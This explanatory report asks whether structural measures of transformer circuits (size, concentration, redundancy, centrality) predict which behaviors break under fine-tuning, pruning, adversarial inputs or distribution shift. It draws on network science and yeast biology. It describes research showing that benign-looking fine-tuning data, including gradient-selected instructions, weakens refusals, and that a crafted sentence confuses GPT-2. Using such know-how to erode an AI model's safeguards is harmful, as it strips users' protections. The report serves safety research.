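# Can the Structure of a Model's Internal Circuits Predict Which Behaviors Are Fragile?

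## Circuits, structural measures and what counts as a fragile behavior

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. Researchers usually study one behavior at a time, such as refusing a harmful request or completing a sentence with the right name, and look for the part of the network, called a circuit, that is enough to produce it. Some circuits depend mostly on one or two components, while others spread over thousands of connections.

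Those differences could matter for safety. After the first training, developers train models on new data, shrink them to save money, and release them to users who try to break them. If a behavior depends on a single component, a small change might destroy it, while a behavior with several parallel routes might survive. It is also possible that a circuit's structure has little to do with how fragile the behavior is. To test this, researchers need a way to find circuits, numbers that describe their structure, and a separate measure of how easily a behavior breaks.

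### The transformer as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. At the end, the model converts the last token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

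A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a shared channel: heads and MLPs "read" from it and "write" to it, and the stream itself does no processing. The heads within a layer work in parallel and each adds its own output, so researchers can study them one by one. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of layer i as

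yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁)

where y₀ is the vector that enters the first layer and fᵢ is whatever the layer computes. Since the input is a plain sum, each term in it counts as a separate connection. The model's computational graph therefore has a node for each head and each MLP, one for the input and one for the logits, and an edge from each node to the later nodes that receive its output.

The number of edges depends on how finely a researcher draws the graph. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, while *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) counts 2,041. The heads in each layer share one input in the smaller graph, but in the larger one every head has three inputs of its own, two that determine which tokens it attends to and one that determines what it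 copies from them. A circuit of 500 edges is therefore about a quarter of the smaller graph and under 2% of the larger.

### The standard example

Many circuit studies use the indirect object identification (IOI) task, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model receives an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and has to continue with "Mary". The score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 and gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

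The circuit Wang and colleagues found has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use that signal to steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group, the name mover heads, copies the remaining name to the output. The task suits circuit research because a small model can do it, the answer is a single token, and changing one name in the sentence changes the answer.

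### How researchers find a circuit

The basic tool is activation patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs of the model. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence and the researcher stores every component's output. In the corrupted run, the model processes a version that lacks the crucial information. For IOI, the second "John" becomes "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. In the patched run, the model processes the original sentence again, but the researcher replaces one component's output with its output from the corrupted run. If the logit difference drops from 3.5 to 1.0, that component accounted for 2.5 points.

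Replacing a component's output in this way is a form of ablation. Researchers can also replace the output with zero or an average. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero and used averages instead, since later components may rely on an earlier component's typical output.

Patching 32,491 edges one by one is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once, from one pass over the corrupted sentence and one forward and one backward pass over the clean one. For an edge from node u to node v, the estimate is

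effect ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Here zᵤ is u's clean output, z′ᵤ is its corrupted output, and ∇ᵥL is the slope of the model's loss with respect to v's input. The formula multiplies how far the input would move by how steeply the loss changes at the starting point.

The estimate fails when the slope at the clean activation is zero. Suppose the score rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays level, and that the activation is 3 on the clean sentence and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the score by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge no importance. To fix this, Hanna and colleagues use EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. With five points, the number they use in practice, the activation takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. Only the first has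 a slope of 1, so the average slope is 0.2 and the estimated drop is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. This is still too low, but the edge now appears in the ranking, and more points bring the estimate closer to the true drop of 1.

The researcher then ranks the edges by the size of their estimated effect and keeps the top k. Different discovery methods can return different circuits for the same behavior.

### Faithfulness and size

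Whether those k edges really are enough is a matter for a further test. The researcher runs the model on clean sentences while every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value, and computes

F(k) = (circuit score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

F is the circuit's faithfulness. It is 0 if the circuit does no better than the fully corrupted model and 1 if the circuit matches the whole model. F can exceed 1 because some components lower the model's score on the right answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can score higher than the whole model.

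Circuit size is the smallest k at which F reaches a chosen threshold. The invented numbers below are for two behaviors, each with a clean score of 4.5 and a corrupted score of 0.5.

| Edges kept (k) | Score, behavior A | F(k), behavior A | Score, behavior B | F(k), behavior B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 1.3 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 0.65 | 2.1 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 3.3 | 0.70 |
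| 400 | 3.7 | 0.80 | 4.1 | 0.90 |
| 800 | 4.1 | 0.90 | 4.3 | 0.95 |

At a threshold of 0.5, behavior A needs 50 edges and behavior B needs 200. At 0.8, both need 400. At 0.9, A needs 800 and B still needs 400. The threshold can therefore determine which behavior has the smaller circuit, and studies use different ones. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses 80% of the model's performance, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) analyzes its circuits at 85%, and Senthil Kumar allows accuracy to fall by at most five percentage points. In *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing a threshold by measuring F at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and reporting the area under the curve.

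In practice, a circuit's faithfulness can rise slowly as edges are added. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) examines sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user whatever the facts. A circuit of 9,776 edges reached a faithfulness of only 16.9%, and one of 99,979 edges reached 76.8%.

### Measures of a circuit's shape

One small invented graph can illustrate all the structural measures. The model has 20 components, one per layer, plus an input node and an output node. Every node can feed every later node, which gives 22 × 21 / 2 = 231 edges. The circuit for one behavior uses four components: A in layer 2, B in layer 5, C in layer 9 and D in layer 14. The input feeds A, B and D. A and B feed C. C and D feed the output. The behavior scores 4 on clean inputs and 0 on corrupted ones. Ablating C alone lowers the score by 2 points, D alone by 1, and A or B alone by 0.5.

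*Size* is four components or seven edges, but the two counts are not interchangeable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that MIB treats a whole node as equivalent to all its outgoing edges. By that rule, the four components count as 54 edges, because each could feed every later layer.

*Density* is the number of edges present divided by the number possible among the circuit's own nodes. Counting the input and output, the circuit has six nodes and 15 possible edges, so its density is 7/15, or 0.47. Sparsity, as Bhaskar and colleagues define it, is the share of the whole model's edges that are not in the circuit, which here is 1 − 7/231, or 0.97. A circuit can therefore be very sparse relative to its model even if its own nodes are densely connected.

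*Concentration* is the extent to which the effect comes from a few components. C alone accounts for 2 of the 4 points, or 50%. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) measures concentration in two ways. One is the drop from ablating the most important head. The other is the number of heads one must ablate to destroy 80% of the behavior, removing the most damaging remaining head at each step. In the example that number is two, since removing C and D blocks every route. A third measure, the participation ratio, needs no threshold. It is the square of the summed effects divided by the sum of the squared effects, here 4² / (2² + 1² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 2.9. The ratio would be 4 if all four components mattered equally and 1 if one component produced the whole effect. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) applies this ratio to attribution scores.

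*Centrality* describes a node's position in the wiring, regardless of its measured effect. The simplest measure, degree, is the number of connections a node has. C has three, and A, B and D have two each. Another is the number of routes from input to output that pass through a node. C lies on two of the three routes, which makes it the hub. A common alternative is betweenness, the extent to which a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. These measures come from general network science, and *Tail Dependence in EU Carbon Markets* (2026) uses them to study carbon prices. Their definitions don't involve neural networks, so any link with fragility needs separate evidence.

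*Redundancy* is the presence of alternatives that can carry the same behavior. C receives its input only from A and B, so ablating both causes a 2-point drop, the same as ablating C. Ablating either A or B alone causes a drop of 0.5. The excess, 2 − (0.5 + 0.5) = 1, measures how much each compensates for the loss of the other. One can also count the routes from input to output that share no component, and here there are two, one through C and one through D.

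Redundancy is the hardest of these properties to see in a circuit. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Each is fully faithful by itself, so a search for the smallest faithful circuit returns only one. The behavior then appears to depend on one small circuit, although it would survive losing that entire circuit.

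*Depth* has two meanings. One is the length of the longest path through the circuit from input to output, which here is three edges. The other is the layer of the model where the effect occurs. Averaging the components' layers, weighted by each component's effect, gives layer 8.9 out of 20.

*Modularity* measures how cleanly a graph divides into groups, relative to a random graph. The usual formula takes the share of edges that fall inside groups and subtracts the share expected if the edges were rewired at random, with each node keeping its number of connections. If the input, A, B and C form one group and D and the output form another, five of the seven edges fall inside a group, or 0.71. The first group has 10 of the 14 edge ends and the second has 4, so the expected share is (10/14)² + (4/14)², or 0.59. The modularity is 0.12, which is a weak division. To measure how separate two behaviors'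 circuits are, researchers usually divide the number of edges the circuits share by the number that appear in either.

### What counts as fragile

A behavior is fragile with respect to a particular perturbation. Pharmacologists use a dose-response curve to plot a drug's effect against the amount given. Researchers can measure fragility the same way, by applying the perturbation in increasing doses and recording how much of the behavior remains. Fragility is the loss per unit of dose, compared with other behaviors or other models under the same perturbation.

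The whole curve matters because which of two behaviors is more fragile can depend on the dose. Suppose that a model retains 70% of its refusals and 98% of its accuracy on IOI after 100 steps of further training, but 40% of its refusals and 30% of its IOI accuracy after 1,000 steps. Refusal is the more fragile behavior at 100 steps and the less fragile at 1,000. Performance can also drop abruptly. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) removes edges one at a time from the circuits of language models that grade text. Accuracy stays fairly stable up to some number of edges and then collapses, so a test at one dose could find little damage or a collapse, depending on the dose chosen.

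The choice of score also changes the curve. In two of the cases that *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports, ablating a circuit shrank the margin between the right answer and its rival, but the right answer still scored higher, so accuracy would not show the change.

This report considers four kinds of perturbation. One is weight updates, which include fine-tuning (further training on new data), unlearning (training meant to erase knowledge or a skill) and direct edits to stored facts. The dose of an update is the number of training steps or examples, or the distance the weights have moved.

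Removal and compression include deleting components, pruning weights and storing weights at lower precision. The dose is the share removed or the precision lost. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) points out that deleting a part after training measures sensitivity to deletion, and that a smaller model trained from the start might do better. These tests also risk being circular. Researchers measure concentration by ablating components, so they should already expect a concentrated behavior to degrade when they ablate its top component. A fair test removes parts by a rule that doesn't depend on the circuit.

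Adversarial inputs are those someone has chosen to make the model fail, and the dose is the attacker's effort or the amount of change allowed. In a simple case, Wang and colleagues exploited their IOI circuit's reliance on detecting a repeated name by repeating the other name too. After John and Mary go to the store, an extra sentence mentions that Mary enjoyed her day, and then John hands over the milk. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time with this addition, up from 0.7% without it. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause.

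Distribution shift is a change in the inputs that no attacker caused, for example from photographs to sketches. Its size has no natural unit. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's expected accuracy over a range of such domains, which gives one number per model rather than a curve of accuracy against the size of the shift.

### Importance, explanation and forecast

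Research on circuits supports three different claims about fragility. The first is that a component matters, meaning that ablating it degrades the behavior. The second is that a structure explains a failure, meaning that a researcher can trace how the failure came about. The third is that a structure measured beforehand predicts a failure that nobody has yet observed. Only the third claim would let a developer know in advance which behaviors to worry about, and evidence for the first two does not establish it.

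In biology, a part's importance to a behavior doesn't always predict whether the behavior will survive losing it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Ablation resembles the sudden silencing, whereas fine-tuning changes many weights together over many steps, so the rest of the network has time to adjust.

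Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found a similar gap in a language model. They took 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they measured each layer's importance by garbling the subject of the sentence and checking how far restoring that layer's clean activity recovered the right answer. Then they edited the layer's weights to make the model give a false answer. At layer 6, the layer's importance for a fact had a slightly negative correlation (−0.13) with edit success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the layer's importance for the particular fact raised this to 94.8%. The study covers one kind of weight update and one measure of importance, but it shows that a valid causal result can be almost useless for prediction. For ordinary fine-tuning, *Decoupling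 Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the layers whose attention patterns change most are not necessarily those with the highest EAP scores.

Explaining how a circuit works comes closer to predicting fragility. Wang and colleagues used their account of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit to design an input that would confuse the model, and it did. But they relied on knowing what the heads do, which took a long manual analysis, and they acknowledge that someone could have found the same sentences without it. The analysis also did not show whether IOI is more or less fragile than any other behavior. A structural score is meant to let researchers make that comparison using only a number.

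Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, borrow from medicine the distinction between diagnosis, which identifies a present condition, and prognosis, which estimates a future risk. Doctors used cholesterol to predict heart disease well before they understood the biology, and a structural score could also be useful before anyone can fully explain why it works. Some researchers already claim to make such forecasts from circuits. Banerjee and colleagues rank image classifiers by how well their circuits hold up across domains, and Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inside-Out*, use circuit measures to choose between models before deployment.

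To test a claim of this kind, researchers must fix the score before they apply the perturbation and test it on enough behaviors or models for a correlation to be meaningful. They must also compare it with a baseline that is easier to measure. Chou and colleagues, for example, compared their markers of the geometry of a model's internal representations with the model's accuracy on familiar data, which can be measured without examining those representations.

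## What theory predicts about structure and failure

Engineers have long calculated how the arrangement of a system's parts affects its chance of failing, and the same calculations apply to small circuits. Circuits of equal size can differ greatly in fragility. Researchers who study larger networks also distinguish random damage from damage aimed at particular nodes. Both approaches deal with removing parts, but fine-tuning changes a model in a different way, so it needs a separate theory.

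### Chains, parallel routes and hubs

Suppose a circuit has six nodes, and a perturbation leaves each one working with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The behavior survives if at least one route from input to output still works.

If the six nodes form a single chain, all of them have to work, and the behavior survives with probability 0.9⁶ = 0.53.

The same six nodes could instead form three parallel chains of two. Each chain works with probability 0.9² = 0.81 and fails with probability 0.19. The behavior is lost only if all three fail, which has probability 0.19³ ≈ 0.007, so it survives with probability 0.993.

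In a hub circuit, three parallel nodes feed one hub, which feeds two parallel nodes. At least one of the first three works with probability 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999, the hub with probability 0.9, and at least one of the last two with probability 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. The whole circuit therefore works with probability 0.999 × 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89. Nearly all of the risk comes from the hub, since the circuit fails 11% of the time and the hub alone fails 10%.

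Size is therefore a poor predictor of fragility here, and so is density. Including connections to the input and output, the hub circuit has ten edges, the parallel circuit nine and the chain seven, but the parallel circuit is the most robust. The robustness ranking also depends on whether an attacker chooses which nodes to remove or they are removed at random. An attacker can destroy the chain or the hub circuit by removing one node but must remove three to destroy the parallel circuit. If two nodes are removed at random, the parallel circuit always survives, while the hub circuit fails in 6 of the 15 possible cases.

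These figures all assume independent failures. Suppose instead that half of each node's failures come from a shared event, which has probability 0.05 and disables all six nodes at once. Each node still works 90% of the time overall.

| Circuit | Independent failures | Half of failures shared | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of six | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Three parallel chains of two | 0.993 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
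| Hub circuit | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When half the failures have a shared cause, the parallel circuit fails about seven times as often as before. Adding more chains would barely help, because survival can't exceed 0.95 however many there are. When all failures have the same cause, the arrangement makes no difference. Backup in a neural network protects a behavior only to the extent that it survives the perturbation that damages the primary circuit.

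The arithmetic also assumes that each part either works or is broken, but ablating a transformer component usually removes only some of the behavior, and other components may make up part of the loss through self-repair. In the invented graph of the previous section, ablating the hub removed two of the four points, and whether that counts as failure depends on the threshold.

### Random failure and targeted removal

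The difference between random and chosen removals is sharper in large networks. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) compared two simulated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, links were placed at random, so most nodes had about four. The other was scale-free, meaning that most nodes had very few links and a few hubs had very many. They measured damage by the average length of the shortest path between two nodes.

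Randomly removing 5% of the nodes left this distance unchanged in the scale-free network. Most of its nodes have few links, so random removal usually hits a node that few paths run through. When the physicists removed the most connected 5% instead, the distance doubled. In the homogeneous network, the choice of nodes hardly mattered because all were about equally important.

The networks also broke apart differently. The homogeneous one fell into small pieces after losing about 28% of its nodes. The scale-free one did so at 18% under attack, but under random failure it had no breaking point and shrank slowly as single nodes dropped off. Albert and colleagues found the same pattern in a map of 6,209 parts of the Internet. Removing 2.5% of them at random had no effect on the average distance, while removing the most connected 2.5% more than tripled it. A later review, *Robustness and resilience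 of complex networks* (2025), makes the general point that the rule for choosing which nodes to remove heavily affects how a network falls apart.

This suggests that a behavior whose circuit has a prominent hub should be fairly robust to random pruning but fragile under targeted ablation. But these experiments measure whether nodes can still reach each other, not whether the system still works. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review by two of the same physicists, notes that error tolerance almost always depends partly on a system's dynamics, but it covers only the wiring. That omission matters for transformers because the residual stream connects nearly every component to every later one. Removing a hub therefore rarely cuts anything off, and the damage comes from the missing information. Circuits also tend to be small, so results about networks of thousands of nodes may not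 apply to the 26 heads of the IOI circuit.

### What happened when biologists tested hubs

Biologists have studied a closely related question for more than two decades, whether a protein's position in a network predicts what happens when a cell loses it. In *Lethality and centrality in protein networks*, Jeong, Mason and colleagues (2001) mapped 2,240 physical interactions among 1,870 yeast proteins and compared each protein's number of interactions with the result of deleting its gene. Deletion killed the cell for about 21% of proteins with five or fewer interactions and about 62% of those with more than 15. The correlation between number of interactions and lethality was 0.75.

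The correlation is high, but it poorly predicts which proteins are essential because hubs are so rare. About 93% of the proteins had five or fewer links, and only 0.7%, roughly a dozen, had more than 15. In every 1,000 proteins, about 195 are essential and have few links, while only about four are essential and among the largest hubs, so protecting only the hubs would miss nearly all the essential proteins.

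Jeong and colleagues attributed the pattern to the hubs' central role in holding the network together. He and Zhang (2006), in *Why Do Hubs Tend to Be Essential in Protein Networks?*, offered a simpler explanation. Suppose that a small share α of interactions are themselves essential, and that these lie at random in the network. Losing either partner in such an interaction kills the cell. A protein with many interactions is then more likely to have at least one essential interaction, wherever it sits. If β is the chance that a protein is essential for some other reason, a protein with k interactions is essential with probability

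P(k) = 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ(1 − β)

To estimate α, He and Zhang counted links between pairs of essential proteins. The real network had 807 such links out of 7,356. In 10,000 randomly rewired versions that kept each protein's number of links, the average was 593. The excess gives an α of about 3%. With their estimate of 12.6% for β, the formula predicts that 15% of proteins with one interaction and 35% of those with ten are essential, close to the observed rates. In new data, 11.9% of 1,952 proteins with no known interactions were essential, close to the 12.6% the formula predicts. After controlling for the number of links, they found that essential proteins were no more central in the wider network than other proteins, as measured by betweenness.

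Two years later, Zotenko, Mestre and colleagues (2008), in *Why Do Hubs in the Yeast Protein Interaction Network Tend To Be Essential*, rejected both explanations. Using six versions of the yeast network, they found that removing all essential proteins fragmented it about as much as removing the same number of nonessential proteins with matching numbers of links. That counts against the idea that hubs are essential because they hold the network together.

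The random-interaction model failed a different test. If essential interactions are distributed at random, two proteins that don't interact should be essential independently of each other. In one network, Zotenko and colleagues examined 1,849 non-interacting pairs that shared at least three partners. Both proteins were essential or both were nonessential in 1,135 of these pairs, while the model predicted about 945.

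Their explanation is that essential proteins cluster in modules, dense groups that carry out one function together, such as building ribosomes. Between 76% and 85% of hubs inside these modules were essential, compared with 13% to 35% of other hubs. Part of that gap arises because the method picks modules that are rich in essential proteins. When the researchers reassigned essentiality at random and repeated the selection, hubs outside the modules were still less often essential, but the gap was smaller. In one network, 43% of the hubs outside the modules were essential under random assignment, compared with 26% in the real data.

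Some later work supports the modular view. Song and Singh (2013), in *From Hub Proteins to Hub Modules*, also treat essentiality as a property of modules. *Simple Topological Features Reflect Dynamics and Modularity in Protein Interaction Networks* (2013) reports that hubs are more often essential if their partners interact with one another. It also reports that hubs with high betweenness are less often essential, although this result was not significant in one of its two networks. However, *Exploiting gene deletion fitness effects in yeast to understand the modular architecture of protein complexes* (2009) finds that proteins in many complexes are not essential more often than others, though they usually have many partners.

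The correlation between connectivity and essentiality may depend on how laboratories detect protein interactions. Khuri and Wuchty (2015), in *Essentiality and centrality in protein interaction networks revisited*, used data from a single method, the yeast two-hybrid test, and found no significant trend between the two in bacteria, yeast or humans. A strong trend appeared only when they restricted the analysis to a small set of proteins chosen so that every other protein interacts with at least one of them. *Influence of Protein Abundance on High-Throughput Protein-Protein Interaction Detection* (2009) suggests a possible reason why results differ between methods. Abundant proteins have more recorded interactions in data from affinity purification, another common method, but two-hybrid data show no significant link with abundance.

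Each of these explanations has a counterpart in a neural network. An attention head with many edges might matter because one of those edges is crucial, or because the head belongs to a group that the behavior depends on as a whole. Its many edges might also be an artifact of the measurement, since a component with large outputs tends to get high attribution scores on all its connections. A correlation between centrality and damage would be consistent with all three explanations, but they lead to different predictions for a new model.

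### Why fine-tuning is not removal

A yeast experiment shows how a measure can predict one kind of change but not another. In *Global genetic rewiring during compensatory evolution in the yeast polarity network*, Kingma, Glazenburg and colleagues (2026) studied cells without Bem1, a protein that yeast needs to grow in one direction. Losing it is highly disruptive, but cells that also lose two other proteins recover almost normal growth. They disrupted genes throughout the genome in normal and recovered cells and compared how well the two tolerated each disruption.

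Tolerance had changed for 883 genes, about 13% of the genome, with increases and decreases almost evenly split. Degree, betweenness and closeness (a protein's average distance from all the others) all failed to predict which genes would change. Kingma and colleagues caution that their network covers only 65% of yeast proteins and that its quality may explain the negative result. The comparison with fine-tuning is also loose, because the yeast adapted by losing genes. Even so, degree was informative about deletion in the same network, where highly connected proteins were still more often essential.

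Fine-tuning changes many weights together, so a behavior can fade even if no single component has failed. These changes all come from the gradient of the loss on the new data. If that gradient weakens a component and its backup together, the backup gives little protection, as in the shared-failure columns of the table above. The changes follow whatever direction improves performance on the new task. They are neither random nor aimed at the behavior, and how much they damage it depends on that direction.

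### The curvature account of safety loss

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of why fine-tuning a model on harmless data, such as math problems, can weaken its refusal of harmful requests. The theory concerns the model's weights rather than its circuits. It treats all n weights as one point in an n-dimensional space and fine-tuning as a path through that space.

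They measure a behavior by the average log-probability that the model gives to the desired responses. If the original model already behaves exactly as intended, no change can improve this number, and for a small change Δθ in the weights the loss is approximately

loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to small weight changes in each direction. Moving the weights a distance δ along a direction with sensitivity λ changes the output distribution by about ½λδ², measured as KL divergence. The theory assumes that λ is large in a few directions, which together form the sensitive subspace, and close to zero in the rest.

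Springer and colleagues first consider what would happen if fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction. A sensitive subspace with d dimensions would receive on average a share d/n of the squared length of the move. With 100 sensitive directions among a billion weights, that is one part in ten million. For a move of length η, the expected loss is

E[loss] ≈ (η² / 2n) × (sum of the sensitivities in all directions)

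By this reasoning, harmless fine-tuning should do almost no damage, and any two unrelated tasks should do about the same amount. In practice, it often weakens refusals quickly, and some tasks weaken them much more than others.

One explanation is that the new task pushes on sensitive weights from the first step. The distance moved into the sensitive subspace then grows in proportion to training time t, and the loss grows as t². Damage can also occur when the first step avoids the subspace almost entirely, because the gradient changes direction as the weights move.

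A hypothetical model with two weights, x and y, shows how fine-tuning can damage safety even if its first step does not. Both weights start at zero. The safety loss is ½λy², and the fine-tuning loss is −x − cxy, with c positive. At the start, only x affects the fine-tuning loss, so training increases x. Once x is positive, increasing y also lowers the fine-tuning loss, so training increases y too. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about ct²/2, so the safety loss is about λc²t⁴/8. A developer who checked only the first gradient would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning does not affect safety.

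The general result has three conditions. Nearly all the sensitivity has to lie in a few directions, the first fine-tuning gradient has to be almost at right angles to them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss has to bend the path toward them. If γ is the strength of that bending, weighted by sensitivity, and ε reflects the small initial overlap, the movement into the sensitive subspace (also weighted by sensitivity) is at least

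(γ/2)t² − εt − (an error of order t³)

Squaring the leading term gives a loss that grows as t⁴. If training lowers a behavior's log-probability by 0.001 after 100 steps, it would lower it by 0.016 after 200 and 0.081 after 300. Springer and colleagues suggest that this growth explains why safety seems to collapse suddenly after a period of apparent stability. It would also mean that a common defense, removing the sensitive component from the updates, works only for a while unless developers keep recalculating which directions are sensitive.

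The t⁴ exponent is less certain than the general mechanism. The proof approximates the loss with an error that can be as large as order t³, which would outweigh the t⁴ term when t is small. The quartic lower bound therefore needs a further assumption that this error is small. The experiments don't settle whether the exponent is correct, because they compare models after fine-tuning and don't fit a curve to the loss during training. The claim that damage is inevitable also applies only where the bending is strong enough. The researchers did not measure the bending, which they consider to require too much computation for models of this size.

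They did check whether sensitivity was concentrated, and found that a few directions dominated in every layer. But they estimated F from only 100 safe responses, after compressing each module's weights to 4,096 dimensions. A matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 directions with nonzero sensitivity, so some concentration would have appeared in any model.

The Overlap Score, used to measure task dependence, is essentially ΔθᵀFΔθ, where Δθ is the actual weight change from fine-tuning. Two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, were fine-tuned on seven datasets, and another model rated the harmfulness of their answers from 1 to 5. When fine-tuning could change all the weights, bad medical advice and risky financial advice had high overlap scores, similar to openly harmful data, while summaries, math problems and random instructions had low scores.

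The Overlap Score did not clearly separate the benign data from 100 ordinary-looking instructions that damage safety, which is the case that most needs explaining. Earlier research had selected these instructions from a standard dataset because their gradients suggested they would damage safety. Training the larger model on them raised its harmfulness to 3.70, compared with 1.76 for 100 random instructions from the same dataset. The score also did not track harmfulness under LoRA, which reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. Because the score is calculated from the finished weight change, developers can use it to identify likely damage before a safety test, but only after they have fine-tuned the model.

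### Which structural measures the theory supports

In the curvature account, a behavior's fragility depends on how sensitivity is spread across directions in weight space, how much the new task's gradient overlaps with the sensitive directions, and how strongly the training path bends toward them. The last two depend on the new task as well as the behavior, so no score computed from the behavior's circuit alone could capture them. The overlap between that circuit and the new task's circuit might approximate them.

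Concentrating a behavior's sensitivity in a few directions makes it more fragile only to some updates. Suppose one behavior has a single sensitive direction with λ = 100, and another has 100 directions with λ = 1. The sensitivities sum to 100 in both cases, so a random update of length η causes the same expected loss, 50η²/n. An update of the same length along the most sensitive direction causes a loss of 50η² in the concentrated behavior and 0.5η² in the spread-out one. Concentration is therefore dangerous when updates are directed along the sensitive directions, much as hubs make a network fragile when they are targeted. An attacker could direct updates this way deliberately, and curvature could also turn them in these directions without anyone intending it.

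The formulas don't include the number of nodes or edges, density, degree, betweenness or depth. These properties could still predict fragility if they correlate with sensitivity or overlap, but the theory gives no reason to expect that they do. A circuit with few nodes also doesn't necessarily have its sensitivity concentrated in a few combinations of weights. A single attention head in GPT-2 small has about 197,000 weights, and a behavior that depends on one head could be sensitive to many combinations of them.

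One result partly links activations, which circuit researchers study, to weights. Springer and colleagues prove that if a behavior's activations and error signals at a layer with d × d weights lie in only r dimensions, then F has at most r × d sensitive directions out of d². With r = 10 and d = 1,000, at most 1% of the directions are sensitive. The result limits how many directions can be sensitive but doesn't show how sensitive they are.

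Redundancy affects λ through F. If a backup fully compensates for a small change in one component, the output stays the same and λ is low in that direction. But λ can still be high in a direction that weakens both the component and its backup. To predict the effect of fine-tuning, researchers would therefore need to know whether a backup exists and whether the two tend to change together.

### Opposite predictions about size

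Theory does not determine whether a small circuit should be more or less fragile than a large one. Extra parts make a circuit more fragile if they are all necessary, because each is another point of failure, but less fragile if they are alternatives that provide backup. For example, a behavior that depends on a chain of two nodes, each working independently with probability 0.9, survives with probability 0.81. Adding four more nodes to the chain lowers survival to 0.53, but adding them as two parallel chains of two raises it to 0.993.

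Random pruning could make the first effect very large. If all 26 heads of the IOI circuit were necessary, removing each with probability 0.1 would leave the behavior intact only 6% of the time. With enough backup among those heads, the same pruning might do little harm. Circuit size alone can't distinguish these cases, because the smallest faithful circuit can omit the backup.

Theory also makes conflicting predictions about fine-tuning. A small circuit may have fewer sensitive weights that an unrelated update could disturb. But if the behavior's total sensitivity is the same, it is concentrated in fewer directions, so an update that moves the weights along one of them does more damage. Small circuits could therefore be more fragile under targeted ablation but less fragile under random pruning, and neither result would show how fragile they are under fine-tuning.

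## Experiments that remove or compress parts of a model

The most direct way to test whether structure matters is to remove parts of a model and see what it can no longer do. Many of these experiments are circular, though, because researchers choose components whose ablation is already known to have an effect, then ablate them. This shows that the components are important but doesn't predict which behaviors are fragile. Measuring the damage to a model's general performance also doesn't show why one behavior is more fragile than another.

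### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three of GPT-2 small's name mover heads at once, the logit difference on the indirect object identification (IOI) task fell by only 5%, even though these heads copy the right name to the output. The researchers then looked for heads that directly affected the output after the ablation, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers".

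In the intact model, only four of these backups behave much like name movers. Of the others, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the repeated name, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the backups form because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors models that still work without them.

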